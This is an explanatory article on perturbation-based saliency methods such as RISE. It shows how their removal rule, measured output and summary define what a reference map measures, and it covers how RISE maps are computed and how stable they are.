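# Perturbation-based saliency methods such as RISE, and their use as ground truth for judging other explanations

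## Background: saliency maps and the missing right answer

An image classifier, now almost always a neural network, takes a picture and returns a number for each category it has learned. A saliency map scores every part of the picture by how much it mattered to one of those numbers, and is usually shown as a heatmap over the picture. Engineers use these maps to check whether a network relies on the object in the picture or on something incidental to it. The many methods for producing them often give different maps for the same network and picture. Perturbation-based methods hide parts of the picture and record how the output changes, and researchers often treat the resulting maps as the standard for judging those from other methods.

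In an example from *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018), ResNet50, a standard network, identified a cow in a photograph of several sheep. The paper's method, Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation, produced a map for the "cow" output that highlighted a black sheep. The network had apparently recognised only the white animals as sheep, and Petsiuk and colleagues suspected that its training data contained few black sheep.

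The number behind a map can be of two sorts. A classifier's last layer produces a class score, or logit, for each category, which can be any real number. In most classifiers a function called softmax then converts the scores $S_c$ into probabilities that add up to one:

$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}$$

The probability of a class can therefore change even when its score does not. Suppose a network has only two classes and gives cow and sheep a score of 3 each, so that both have probability 0.5. If hiding the white sheep lowers the sheep score to 1, the probability of cow rises to 0.88, although its score is still 3. For this reason, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used scores in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* when they synthesised images typical of a class. They used scores for their saliency maps too. In some networks, the classes do not compete for a fixed total of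 probability. The network that classified the sheep photograph, for example, gave a photograph of two birds 100% for bird and 39% for person.

### How the maps are made

Most of the explanations that researchers test are computed from derivatives. The plain gradient measures how fast the class score changes as each pixel changes by a tiny amount. Simonyan and colleagues took the largest absolute value across a pixel's colour channels as the pixel's saliency, and one backward pass yields the whole map. Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the pixel's value. *Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes the product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) points out that if black has the value zero, this multiplication prevents the map from ever highlighting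 a black ball on a white background.

Both methods also fail where the output has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a network with a single input, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The output climbs from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays there. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though increasing x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1. Their method, Integrated Gradients, picks a baseline input such as a black image, averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the real input, and multiplies by the difference between the two inputs. With a baseline of x = 0, the average gradient is 1/2 and the difference is 2, so x gets a score of 1, which is the full change in output. In general, the scores add up to the output for the real input minus the output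 for the baseline.

SmoothGrad aims to reduce the speckle that makes gradient maps hard to read. Smilkov and colleagues attributed the speckle to derivatives that fluctuate sharply between nearly identical images, so they made many copies of the image, added random noise to each, computed a map for each copy and averaged the maps. They saw little change beyond 50 copies.

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) stops the backward pass at the last convolutional layer, whose output is a stack of coarse grids that each respond to a different visual pattern. It weights each grid by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that grid, adds the weighted grids together and sets negative values to zero. For the VGG network, this gives a map of only 14 by 14 cells, which it stretches over the image.

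Attention maps can be computed without derivatives. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, and at each layer its attention weights determine how much information passes from each patch to every other. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (Jia, Zhao and Li, 2026) uses a version called Attention Rollout. This method averages the weights within each layer, allows for the connections that bypass attention, and multiplies the layers together. The resulting map estimates each patch's contribution to the vector from which the network computes its answer, and is the same whichever class is being explained.

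Masking methods use only the network's inputs and outputs. Zeiler and Fergus, in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), slid a grey square across the image and recorded the classifier's output at each position. LIME hides random sets of superpixels (patches of similar neighbouring pixels) and fits a simple model that predicts the output from which patches are visible. This model is typically a linear regression, according to the benchmark study *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), and its coefficients form the saliency map. SHAP estimates each region's Shapley value, a measure from game theory equal to the region's average contribution over all the orders in which the regions could be revealed. RISE averages thousands of random masks, each weighted by the model's score on what the mask leaves visible. These methods require a lot of computation. Zhang, Han and colleagues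 (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, estimate that perturbation needs at least one model run per input feature, while a gradient needs one or a few passes.

Because there are so many saliency methods, their maps often conflict. In an example from Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Saliency Maps*, a network labelled an image of a dog posed with a book "greyhound" with 35% probability. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad highlighted the dog and some areas around the book, while Grad-CAM highlighted only the book. Grad-CAM may have failed, or the network may have relied on the book, and we can't tell which by inspecting the maps.

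### Why people cannot supply the answer

An obvious remedy is to compare saliency maps with human annotations. Many image datasets include boxes or outlines that annotators drew around each object, and a map can be judged good if its high values fall inside them. In the simplest version, the pointing game, a map scores a hit when its highest-valued point lies within the box.

A box marks where the car is, but a network may have recognised the car partly by the road. Petsiuk and colleagues argue that a map highlighting the road is then correct about the network but scores lower for it. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) uses nearly the same example, a highway behind a car, to define a spurious cue, which is something that accompanies the label in the training data without causing it. Ordinary training does not stop a network from relying on such cues,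 so the cases where boxes mislead are also the ones an engineer most wants to find.

Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network on image-search results to tell doctors from nurses, and it reached only 82% accuracy on a more balanced test set. Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they added female doctors and male nurses to the training set, accuracy rose to 90%. An annotator who had outlined the white coats and stethoscopes as the right answer would have marked those maps as failures.

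Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model used, and plausibility is how convincing it is to people. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that human judgement can measure only plausibility, because people who already knew how the model reached its answer would not need the explanation. They also reject human labels as a measure of faithfulness, since an explanation must work for wrong predictions too, where what the model should have done is irrelevant. Yet *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) notes that researchers often score explanations by their resemblance to human highlights, which measures plausibility.

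Testing whether an explanation is useful doesn't show whether it is true of the model either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system for text that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model when content words were highlighted, and they would make better decisions, even though none of the highlights showed how the model reached its answer.

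In measurements too, an explanation can do well on one property and badly on the other. On photographs of defective industrial parts, Jia and colleagues compared Attention Rollout on a small vision transformer with Grad-CAM on three other networks. Attention Rollout overlapped best with the human-drawn defect outlines, scoring 0.24 against 0.10 to 0.14 for the others. It did worst of the four when they removed pixels in the order each map ranked them and tracked how fast the network's confidence fell. The comparison is loose because each explanation came with its own network.

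### The case for masking

When we say that a region mattered to an output, we usually mean that the output would have been different without it. Masking tests this by, for example, covering the black sheep and running the same network again to see whether the cow score falls. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) describes perturbation methods as treating attribution as "an input-output experiment". Their claim to authority rests on the fact that they intervene on the input and observe the effect.

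Inferring what the output depends on from gradients or attention weights takes an extra assumption, because a gradient describes the effect of a very small change and attention weights describe how information moves between patches. The assumption fails for the levelled-off function above, whereas a masking experiment that replaces x = 2 with x = 0 shows the output drop from 1 to 0. Something similar happened with one of the semiconductor wafer maps that Jia and colleagues examined. Grad-CAM highlighted the lower left corner, far from the cluster of defects in the centre, while an occlusion map of the same network highlighted the centre.

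Masking also treats different networks alike. Sundararajan and colleagues hold that two networks with identical outputs for every input should receive identical attributions, even if they are built differently. Several popular methods break this rule, but a masking method cannot if it uses the same masks for both networks, because it relies only on their outputs. For the same reason, it runs unchanged on a convolutional network, a transformer or a commercial model whose internals are secret. It also does not depend on annotators' opinions.

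The argument is good, but people sometimes conclude too much from it. Masking shows that an output depends on a region, but not how the network computes that output. Two networks that behave identically but work differently inside will give the same results in every masking experiment. A map with one number per region also assumes that regions contribute independently, which Jacovi and Goldberg list among the field's working assumptions but decline to endorse. Finally, the hidden region has to be filled with something, so the output may fall merely because the edited picture looks like nothing in the training data.

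That last worry led Sundararajan and colleagues to turn from empirical tests to axioms, because they found no test that could separate artefacts of the edited data from faults in the model or the attribution method. But axioms leave the choice of method open too. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁, while the Shapley value splits it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result is somewhat subjective. The November 2026 thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, which researchers approach through proxies that rest on different assumptions. Masking is one of those proxies, and its advantage is that its assumptions are explicit, so an experimenter can vary them.

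### Three uses of masking as a standard

Studies that lean on masking do so in one of three ways, and the results do not carry over automatically from one to another.

One way to judge an explanation without a known right answer is to compute a reference map by masking and measure how closely the explanation matches it. Selvaraju and colleagues used occlusion maps, which they called the obvious choice of reference. They measured rank correlation, which is 1 when two maps have the same ordering and 0 when their orderings are uncorrelated. Across 2,510 photographs, the correlation with the occlusion map was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.261 for a sharpened variant, compared with 0.168 to 0.220 for three earlier methods. They concluded that Grad-CAM was more faithful. The results support that conclusion only to the extent that the occlusion map is a sound reference, and even the highest correlation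 leaves most of the ranking unexplained.

Masking can also test an explanation without a reference map. The deletion score measures how fast the model's output falls as the experimenter removes the pixels that the explanation ranks highest, and the insertion score measures how fast it rises as the experimenter restores them. Both scores can be computed for any map, including one made by masking. When Petsiuk and colleagues compared four methods on ImageNet photographs, RISE came first and the sliding occlusion window came last on both networks and both scores. The occlusion window therefore did worse than Grad-CAM, although the same kind of map had served as the reference for judging Grad-CAM. The window settings may account for some of this, but a study that reports agreement with "masking" still has to specify which masking method it used.

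RISE can also serve as a control when comparing explanation methods. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) reports that this has been its main use in that field, where it remains a research tool because it requires so much computation. Jia and colleagues used RISE to find out why explanations seemed much more faithful for some networks than for others. On wafer maps, four networks explained by their usual methods had deletion scores from 0.221 to 0.544, where lower is better. When RISE explained all four, the scores ranged from 0.091 to 0.130. Most of the gap therefore came from the explanation methods rather than the networks, which would have been hard to show without a method that treats every network alike.

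The same control did poorly on their photographs of industrial parts. RISE scored between 0.656 and 0.938, and Grad-CAM beat it on all three networks where they applied both. They suspected that the mask cells were too coarse for small defects and tried grids two and four times finer, but RISE still did worse than Grad-CAM on all three networks.

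## Deciding what the reference should measure

RISE and the occlusion window both hide parts of an image and measure the same output, yet Petsiuk and colleagues ranked RISE first and the occlusion window last. One large difference is how they turn the masked runs into scores. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) analyzed 26 published methods of this kind in *Explaining by Removing* and found that three choices specify each one.

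### Removal, output and summary

The first choice is what to put in place of a removed region. The second is which output to measure, such as the probability of one class. These two choices define a function $v(S)$, the output when the regions in the set $S$ are visible and all the others are hidden. With $d$ regions there are $2^d$ such sets, or about 563 trillion for a 7 by 7 grid. That is too many values to read, so the third choice is how to summarise them, either as one number per region or as a single set of important regions.

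Any removal rule can be combined with any output and any summary. Covert and colleagues tested 80 combinations, 68 of them new. They classify five well-known methods as follows.

| Method | What fills a hidden region | Output watched | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Zeros | Prediction | Leave-one-out score |
| LIME for images | A fixed value, such as grey | Prediction | Linear fit |
| KernelSHAP | Values from other examples in the data | Prediction | Shapley value |
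| RISE | Zeros | Prediction | Mean when included |
| Extremal perturbations | Blur | Prediction | Best region of a fixed size |

KernelSHAP is the version of SHAP that works on any model. Extremal perturbations, a 2019 method, searches for the region that best preserves the output when everything else is blurred. The table simplifies a little. For instance, Zeiler and Fergus used a grey square for occlusion, and blurring leaves traces of the original image.

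All five methods track the model's prediction, but each summarizes it differently. A study that replaces occlusion with RISE as its reference therefore measures a different quantity, even if it keeps the same replacement value.

### The formulas

The leave-one-out score is the fall in the output when one region disappears from an otherwise intact image. If $D$ is the set of all regions, region $i$ gets

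$$L_i = v(D) - v(D \setminus \{i\})$$

This takes one run per region, plus one on the intact image. The reverse measurement starts with every region hidden and reveals only one, which gives $v(\{i\}) - v(\varnothing)$.

The mean when included averages the output over random masks that leave the region visible:

$$R_i = \mathbb{E}[\,v(S) \mid i \in S\,]$$

Petsiuk and colleagues define importance this way on the reasoning that the output will be high when a mask happens to preserve the pixels that matter. The average depends on how the masks are drawn, and in particular on the probability $p$ that a region stays visible. (Covert and colleagues use $p$ for the probability of hiding it, which makes no difference at one half.)

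The Shapley value looks at every set of other regions, takes the rise in output when region $i$ joins the set, and averages the rises so that each size of set counts equally:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{S \subseteq D\setminus\{i\}} \binom{d-1}{|S|}^{-1}\big(v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big)$$

Shapley values add up to $v(D) - v(\varnothing)$, the change in output from the fully hidden to the fully visible image. A region that never changes the output gets zero.

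A linear fit approximates $v$ by a constant plus one coefficient for each visible region:

$$g(S) = c_0 + \sum_{j \in S} c_j$$

It picks the coefficients that minimise the weighted squared error

$$\sum_{S} w(S)\,\big[v(S) - g(S)\big]^2 + \text{penalty}$$

where $w(S)$ is the weight on each set and the penalty, which is optional, favours simpler fits. The weights matter more than they seem to. Covert and colleagues prove that, without a penalty, putting weight only on the intact image and on images with one region missing yields the leave-one-out scores. The weights

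$$w(S)=\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}$$

yield the Shapley values, which is how KernelSHAP estimates them. These weights are infinite for the empty set and the full set, so the fit has to match the model exactly at both ends. A study that names LIME as its reference without giving the weights and the penalty has left the summary open.

The last summary returns a region instead of scores. The smallest sufficient region is the smallest set that keeps the output above a threshold $t$ by itself:

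$$S^* = \arg\min_S |S| \quad\text{such that}\quad v(S)\ge t$$

Extremal perturbations turn the problem around, fixing the size at $k$ regions and looking for the set of that size with the highest output.

### Two small models

Suppose a photograph contains two dogs, in regions A and B, and a dog's lead in region C. A model's output for "dog" is 0.9 if at least one dog is visible and 0.1 otherwise. In a second photograph, A and B are the wheels of a bicycle and C is a patch of road. The output for "bicycle" is 0.9 if both wheels are visible and 0.1 otherwise. Region C affects neither output. Each region is either shown or hidden, so each photograph has eight possible masks, and every summary can be worked out by hand.

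| Summary | Dogs (A or B is enough): A, B, C | Bicycle (A and B both needed): A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out score | 0, 0, 0 | 0.8, 0.8, 0 |
| Region revealed alone | 0.8, 0.8, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Mean when included, half the regions hidden | 0.9, 0.9, 0.7 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.3 |
| Shapley value | 0.4, 0.4, 0 | 0.4, 0.4, 0 |
| Linear fit, equal weights | 0.4, 0.4, 0 | 0.4, 0.4, 0 |
| Smallest region with output of at least 0.8 | A alone or B alone | A and B |

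Leave-one-out gives each dog a score of zero, because hiding one leaves the other in view. The zeros correctly measure the effect of hiding one dog alone, but anyone who took them to mean that the model does not use these regions would conclude that it recognises dogs without using either dog. The same problem can arise in an audit. If the network that distinguished doctors from nurses could do so from either the face or the white coat alone, leave-one-out would give the face a score near zero in any picture that also showed the coat.

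Covert and colleagues encountered this problem with handwritten digits. They removed pixels using a second network, trained to reproduce the first network's predictions from incomplete images. Removing any single pixel had a negligible effect because its neighbours carried nearly the same information, so the leave-one-out map for a four was mostly noise. The Shapley map for the same digit highlighted the areas at the top and bottom that distinguish it from an eight or a nine.

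The mean when included for dog A is the average over the four masks that leave it visible, which is 0.9 because all four give 0.9. The lead is also visible in four masks, three of which also show a dog, so its mean is (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.1)/4 = 0.7. For the bicycle, only two of the four masks that show wheel A also show wheel B, so wheel A's mean is 0.5. Only one of the four masks that show the road has both wheels, so the road's mean is 0.3.

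A region's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that region is revealed, taken over all six possible orders. In the dog photograph, the output jumps by 0.8 when the first dog appears. Dog A comes before dog B in three of the six orders, so it gets half of the 0.8. In the bicycle photograph, the jump comes when the second wheel appears. Wheel A comes after wheel B in three of the six orders, so it also gets half. The scores are identical even though the two models combine their evidence in opposite ways.

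The linear fit has the same limitation. With equal weights, its constant is 0.3 for the dogs and −0.1 for the bicycle, and each relevant region adds 0.4. For the dogs, it predicts 0.3, 0.7 and 1.1 with none, one or both visible, while the true outputs are 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9. Every prediction is off by 0.2, for the bicycle as well as the dogs, so even the best available coefficients describe neither model.

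The smallest sufficient region does separate the two cases, but there can be ties. For the dogs, a search would arbitrarily return one animal and leave the other unmarked. Fixing the region's size, as extremal perturbations do, makes the result depend on that size as well. With $k=1$, the best region in the bicycle photograph could be either wheel or the road, since each alone scores 0.1. Related methods look for the smallest region whose removal destroys the prediction. This reverses the two cases, since both dogs must be removed but removing either wheel is enough.

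So a reference map made of Shapley values can't show whether two regions were substitutes or were both required. Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, measured how often this matters for models of tabular data. Oh compares a feature's standalone effect, when everything else comes from another example, with its in-context effect, when only that feature is replaced. These correspond to the "revealed alone" and leave-one-out rows above. The in-context effect minus the standalone effect is −0.8 for each dog and +0.8 for each wheel. Oh's rules label the dogs "redundant" and the wheels "amplified", meaning the context strengthens the wheels' effect. Across eight real datasets, 45% to 57% of feature pairs with nearly identical SHAP values received different labels.

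Oh says that the labels don't detect interactions better than dedicated interaction indices, which found the interacting pairs slightly more often on models fitted to synthetic data. But anyone building a reference map could report the two extra numbers next to it. With a fixed replacement value, they need only two masked runs per region, plus runs on the fully hidden and fully visible images.

### What a RISE score contains

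In the table, the lead has a RISE score of 0.7 although the model ignores it. That is higher than the 0.5 for a wheel that the bicycle model needs, because a RISE score mixes a region's effect with the average output over all the masks.

Call the average output over all masks $m$, the average over masks that show region $i$ $m_i^{+}$, and the average over masks that hide it $m_i^{-}$. The region is visible with probability $p$, so

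$$m = p\,m_i^{+} + (1-p)\,m_i^{-}$$

The RISE score is $m_i^{+}$. Subtracting $m$ from it gives $(1-p)(m_i^{+}-m_i^{-})$, and therefore

$$R_i = m + (1-p)\,(m_i^{+} - m_i^{-})$$

In the dog photograph, with $p = 1/2$, the average over all eight masks is $m = 0.7$. The average is 0.9 when dog A is visible and 0.5 when it is hidden, so dog A's score is 0.7 + 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.9. The average is 0.7 whether the lead is visible or hidden, so the lead's score is equal to $m$.

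If the masks hide each region independently, the difference $m_i^{+}-m_i^{-}$ has a clear meaning. The other regions then follow the same distribution whether region $i$ is visible or hidden, so the only systematic change between the two averages is region $i$ itself. At $p=1/2$, all $2^{d-1}$ combinations of the other regions are equally likely, and the difference becomes

$$\beta_i = \frac{1}{2^{d-1}}\sum_{S\subseteq D\setminus\{i\}}\big(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big)$$

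This is the Banzhaf value, which game theorists devised to measure the power of individual voters. Covert and colleagues point out the connection and note that RISE keeps only the average with the region visible. The identity shows that subtracting the average output over all masks from the map and dividing by $1-p$ gives the difference between the two averages, without further runs of the model. The identity holds exactly for independent cells, but the smoothed and shifted masks that RISE uses in practice make neighbouring pixels depend on each other.

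Since $m$ is the same for every region, the correction doesn't change a map's ranking of regions or its correlation with another map. It does affect any measure that depends on where zero is. A raw RISE map of probabilities is almost always positive everywhere, so its sign doesn't show whether a region raises or lowers the output. Without the correction, the share of the map's total inside a box, or a comparison of scores between two photographs, can mostly reflect $m$.

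This may partly explain a result from Covert and colleagues, who compared explanations of income predictions for 256 people from a census. By Euclidean distance, the "mean when included" summary was much further from the other summaries than they were from one another. Adding a constant to every score would increase that distance even if the rankings agreed perfectly.

Yang, Folke and Shafto (2021), in *Abstraction, Validation, and Generalization for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, instead interpret RISE as the expected mask given that the model predicted the class. With the random masks as the prior, Bayes' rule gives a region an expected visibility of $p\,R_i/m$, so an irrelevant region stays at its prior value, $p$. At $p = 1/2$, each dog rises to 0.64 and each wheel to 0.83, while the lead and the road stay at 0.5. The ranking within a picture doesn't change, but the neutral value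 is now fixed at $p$.

The definition also has to specify how much of the image to hide. Marichal and Mathonet (2010), in *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games*, show that for any $p$ the visible-minus-hidden difference is the coefficient of the best linear fit when each set is weighted by its probability of being drawn. Fitting a linear model to a very large number of RISE's masks would therefore give the same numbers. The difference is $0.8(1-p)$ for each dog and $0.8p$ for each wheel. When 90% of the regions are visible, each dog gets 0.08 and each wheel 0.72, and when 10% are visible these values are reversed. The difference approaches the leave-one-out score as $p$ approaches 1, and the effect of revealing the region alone as $p$ approaches 0. Marichal and Mathonet also prove that averaging the difference over all values of $p$ gives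 the Shapley value, which is why each dog and each wheel has a Shapley value of 0.4.

The Banzhaf and Shapley values agree in these small pictures, but they differ when many regions can substitute for one another. Suppose a dog covers ten cells and the model needs to see only one of them. At $p=1/2$, a cell matters only when the other nine are all hidden, which happens in one of every 512 masks. Its Banzhaf value is 0.8/512, or about 0.0016, and its RISE score exceeds that of an irrelevant cell by half as much. Its Shapley value is 0.08, and the ten cells together account for the full 0.8. A RISE map of this dog would be almost flat, and sampling noise could easily hide the little contrast there is. Leaving only 10% of the cells visible would raise the average effect of revealing one of the dog's cells to about 0.31. But if the model needed all ten cells at once, the same change would make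 that effect far smaller, so no single value of $p$ works for every picture.

With the same masks at $p=1/2$, the mean when included and the Banzhaf value should rank regions identically and so do equally well in any test that uses only the ranking, but in practice they may not. Covert and colleagues computed both for 100 handwritten digits, removed the top-ranked pixels first and measured how much the model's loss rose. The mean when included scored 9.5 and the Banzhaf value 5.6, where higher is better. Exact values computed from the same distribution of masks could not differ this much, so the gap must come from sampling.

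### The choice of output

A real network would probably not give exactly the same output for one visible dog as for two in a photograph like the one above. Suppose instead that the log-odds of "dog", $\log\frac{P}{1-P}$, are −2 when both animals are hidden, and that each visible dog adds 4. The dogs then contribute equally and independently to the log-odds. The probability is 0.12 with no dog visible, 0.88 with one and 0.998 with both. Revealing the first dog adds 0.76 to the probability and revealing the second adds only 0.12, so on the probability scale the dogs look like substitutes. Oh's rules would class them as redundant if the output measured were the probability, but as standalone if it were the log-odds.

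Probability and log-odds are both valid ways to measure a region's importance. If an alarm goes off when the probability of "dog" passes 0.8, one dog is enough to trigger it and the second hardly matters. But probability is a misleading measure of how much evidence the network drew from each dog, because it can't go above 1. The floor at 0 has a similar effect. A region that raises the probability from one in a million to one in a thousand adds 6.9 to the log-odds but almost nothing to an average of probabilities.

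Raw class scores avoid the ceiling but lose the comparison with other classes. In the earlier cow and sheep example, a reference map based on the cow score would give the white sheep no importance, while one based on the cow probability would show them as evidence against "cow". Scores are also partly arbitrary, because adding the same number to every class score leaves all the probabilities unchanged. If that number varies from image to image, two networks can produce identical probabilities but different masking maps for a class score. Log-odds depend only on the probabilities, so they avoid this problem. In a two-class classifier, they equal the difference between the two scores.

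Researchers have not settled on one output. Petsiuk et al. and Oh use the probability, while *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of attribution methods by Sarpong and Commey (2026), takes the class score as standard for models with several classes. Some methods use the model's loss, which measures how far the prediction is from the correct label. For the photograph of the black sheep, a loss map would explain how well the network recognised sheep, but little about why it reported a cow.

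A reference should normally measure the same output that the explanation being tested is meant to explain. Grad-CAM explains the class score, so comparing it with a RISE map computed from probabilities changes both the output and the method, and it would be hard to tell which change caused a poor match.

### Why the removal rule belongs in the definition

The rule for filling hidden regions can also change which regions get credit, even when the summary and the output stay the same. In the two small models, a hidden region held no evidence. Some methods instead average the model's output over the region's plausible contents, given what is still visible.

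Suppose the lead in region C appears in the data if and only if there is a dog in region A. With only the lead visible, every plausible completion of the photograph contains a dog, so the average output is 0.9. If dogs are rare enough that the average with everything hidden stays close to 0.1, then A, B or C alone is now sufficient. The Shapley values change from 0.4, 0.4 and 0 to about 0.27 each, although the model still doesn't use the lead. Covert and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of removal can make an unused feature look important. They think it is useful for finding hidden influences, such as a sensitive attribute that affects predictions through its correlates, but suggest other removal rules for people who want to know how the model computes its answer. A reference for judging faithfulness serves this second purpose, so a study that averages over plausible completions needs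 a specific reason to do so.

*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) makes a similar point mathematically. It recovers several existing methods as averages under different probability distributions, so an attribution has a definite value only after someone chooses the distribution. Sarpong and Commey go further: "There is no assumption-free feature-attribution method." They propose a ten-item checklist so that authors report their assumptions along with the heatmap.

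For the sheep photograph, a usable definition of the reference might use random masks that keep each cell independently with probability one half and set hidden cells to black. A cell's score would be the mean log-odds of "cow" when the cell is visible minus the mean when it is hidden. If any part of this definition were missing, two laboratories could follow the instructions correctly and produce different maps of the same network, and Grad-CAM might match one map but not the other. The term "the perturbation ground truth" has no specific meaning until a study states these choices.

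## Computing a RISE map and checking that it is stable

A definition like the one for the sheep photograph specifies the quantity a reference map should contain. Even a 7 by 7 grid has far too many possible masks to run, so RISE estimates this quantity from a few thousand random ones. Two people who run the same code on the same photograph will therefore get slightly different maps. They need to know how much the maps differ before they can use either one as a standard.

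### The algorithm

The simplest scheme would hide each pixel at random. Petsiuk and colleagues rejected it because slight changes to scattered pixels can swing a network's output, and because a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has so many possible masks that a few thousand would sample them poorly. They draw the masks on a coarse grid instead:

1. Draw a grid of 7 by 7 cells and set each cell to 1 (visible) with probability $p$ and to 0 (hidden) otherwise.
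2. Enlarge the grid to 256 by 256 pixels by bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring cells into each other, so that the mask now holds values between 0 and 1.
3. Cut out a window of 224 by 224 pixels, shifted at random by up to 32 pixels in each direction, so that the cell borders fall in a different place each time.
4. Multiply the photograph by the mask, run the network on the result and record the probability of the class.
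5. After $N$ masks, add the masks together, each multiplied by its probability, and divide by $N$ times the expected mask.

For a pixel $\lambda$ of the image $I$, this gives

$$\hat R(\lambda) = \frac{1}{N\,\mathbb{E}[M(\lambda)]}\sum_{n=1}^{N} f(I\odot M_n)\,M_n(\lambda)$$

where $M_n$ is the $n$-th mask, $f$ is the class probability and $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The expected mask equals $p$ everywhere. Jia and colleagues leave out the division, which changes the scale of the map but not its ranking.

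RISE originally used $p = 0.5$, with 4,000 masks for the VGG16 network and 8,000 for ResNet50. Each mask multiplies the image after preprocessing, when zero represents the average colour of the training images, so hidden areas fade to a flat mid-tone rather than black.

Interpolating the masks can leave a pixel partly visible. Covert and colleagues note that the formula equals the average score over the masks that include a pixel only if we ignore this step. With interpolation, each mask counts towards a pixel's average in proportion to the fraction of the pixel's brightness it keeps. Dimmed pixels can still carry information. Sakowicz (2022), in *Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods*, darkened 50 ImageNet photographs evenly and found that 40% of the original brightness was enough for the network to rank the right class first in 90% of them. A mask with $p = 0.5$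 may therefore hide much less than half of the information the network can use.

A small example shows the arithmetic. Suppose an image has four cells, $p$ is 0.5, and four random masks give these scores:

| Mask | Visible cells | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B | 0.9 |
| 2 | A, D | 0.8 |
| 3 | B, C | 0.2 |
| 4 | B, C, D | 0.1 |

The divisor is $4 \times 0.5 = 2$ for every cell. Cell A gets (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85, B gets (0.9 + 0.2 + 0.1)/2 = 0.6, C gets 0.15 and D gets 0.45. But B was visible in three masks instead of the expected two. Its average score over those three masks is only 0.4, while D's average over its two is 0.45. The formula ranks B above D only because B was visible more often. With thousands of masks the counts even out, but never completely, and the remaining imbalance is the main source of noise in many RISE maps.

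### The original results

Besides the deletion and insertion scores, Petsiuk and colleagues tested RISE with the pointing game on two collections of everyday photographs, PASCAL VOC and MSCOCO. They took the other methods' figures from published work. Those methods all need access to the network's internals. The table compares RISE with the two strongest, CAM (the forerunner of Grad-CAM) and c-MWP, which passes a class's score back through the network and contrasts it with the evidence against the class.

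| Network and photographs | RISE | c-MWP | CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, VOC | 87.33% | 80.00% | – |
| VGG16, MSCOCO | 50.71% | 49.60% | – |
| ResNet50, VOC | 88.94% | 89.20% | 90.60% |
| ResNet50, MSCOCO | 55.58% | 57.4% | 58.4% |

RISE was clearly the best in only one of the four rows, and with ResNet50 it came third both times. That is still a good result for a method that uses only the model's inputs and outputs. However, a hit shows that the map agrees with an annotator, not that it is faithful to the model.

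Over three runs with fresh masks, the accuracies varied by 0.1 to 0.6 percentage points, which Petsiuk and colleagues took as evidence that the randomness of the masks does little harm. But this shows only that the average accuracy is stable. Errors on single maps cancel out over thousands of photographs, and the accuracy depends only on where each map peaks, whereas studies that use RISE as a reference usually rely on the whole ranking within each map.

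The RISE paper describes the method as "heavy in computation" and its maps as sometimes noisy, especially when a photograph contains objects of varying sizes. In two of the paper's failure examples, the map finds the important features but also covers the background with blotches, which the paper attributes partly to using only a subset of the possible masks.

Computing a RISE map for each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, with 8,000 masks per image, takes 400 million runs of the network. The runs are independent, so they can be done in parallel. Sakowicz ran the network with 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers, which can nearly halve the time. The resulting maps had a correlation above 0.9999 with the 32-bit maps from the same masks.

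### Object detectors

When RISE explains a classifier, it can use the class probability as the weight of a mask. An object detector returns a list of boxes, each with its own class probabilities, and the list changes whenever part of the image is masked. Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues adapted RISE to detectors in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*. Their method, D-RISE, uses the same masks but weights them differently.

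To explain a target detection $t$, D-RISE runs the detector on each masked image and compares every proposed box $j$ with the target:

$$s(t,j) = \mathrm{IoU}(L_t,L_j)\cdot\frac{P_t\cdot P_j}{\lVert P_t\rVert\,\lVert P_j\rVert}\cdot O_j$$

The first factor is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The second is the cosine similarity of their class probabilities. The third is the detector's confidence that the box contains any object, which is omitted for detectors that don't report it. Because the factors are multiplied, a proposal scores well only if every factor is high. The mask's weight is the score of the best-matching proposal.

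The target is only a box and a label, so it doesn't have to come from the detector, and D-RISE can also be applied to objects that the detector missed. In one photograph the detector missed a backpack, but the map for its box highlighted the straps, which suggests that the network had responded to the relevant features and lost the object at a later stage.

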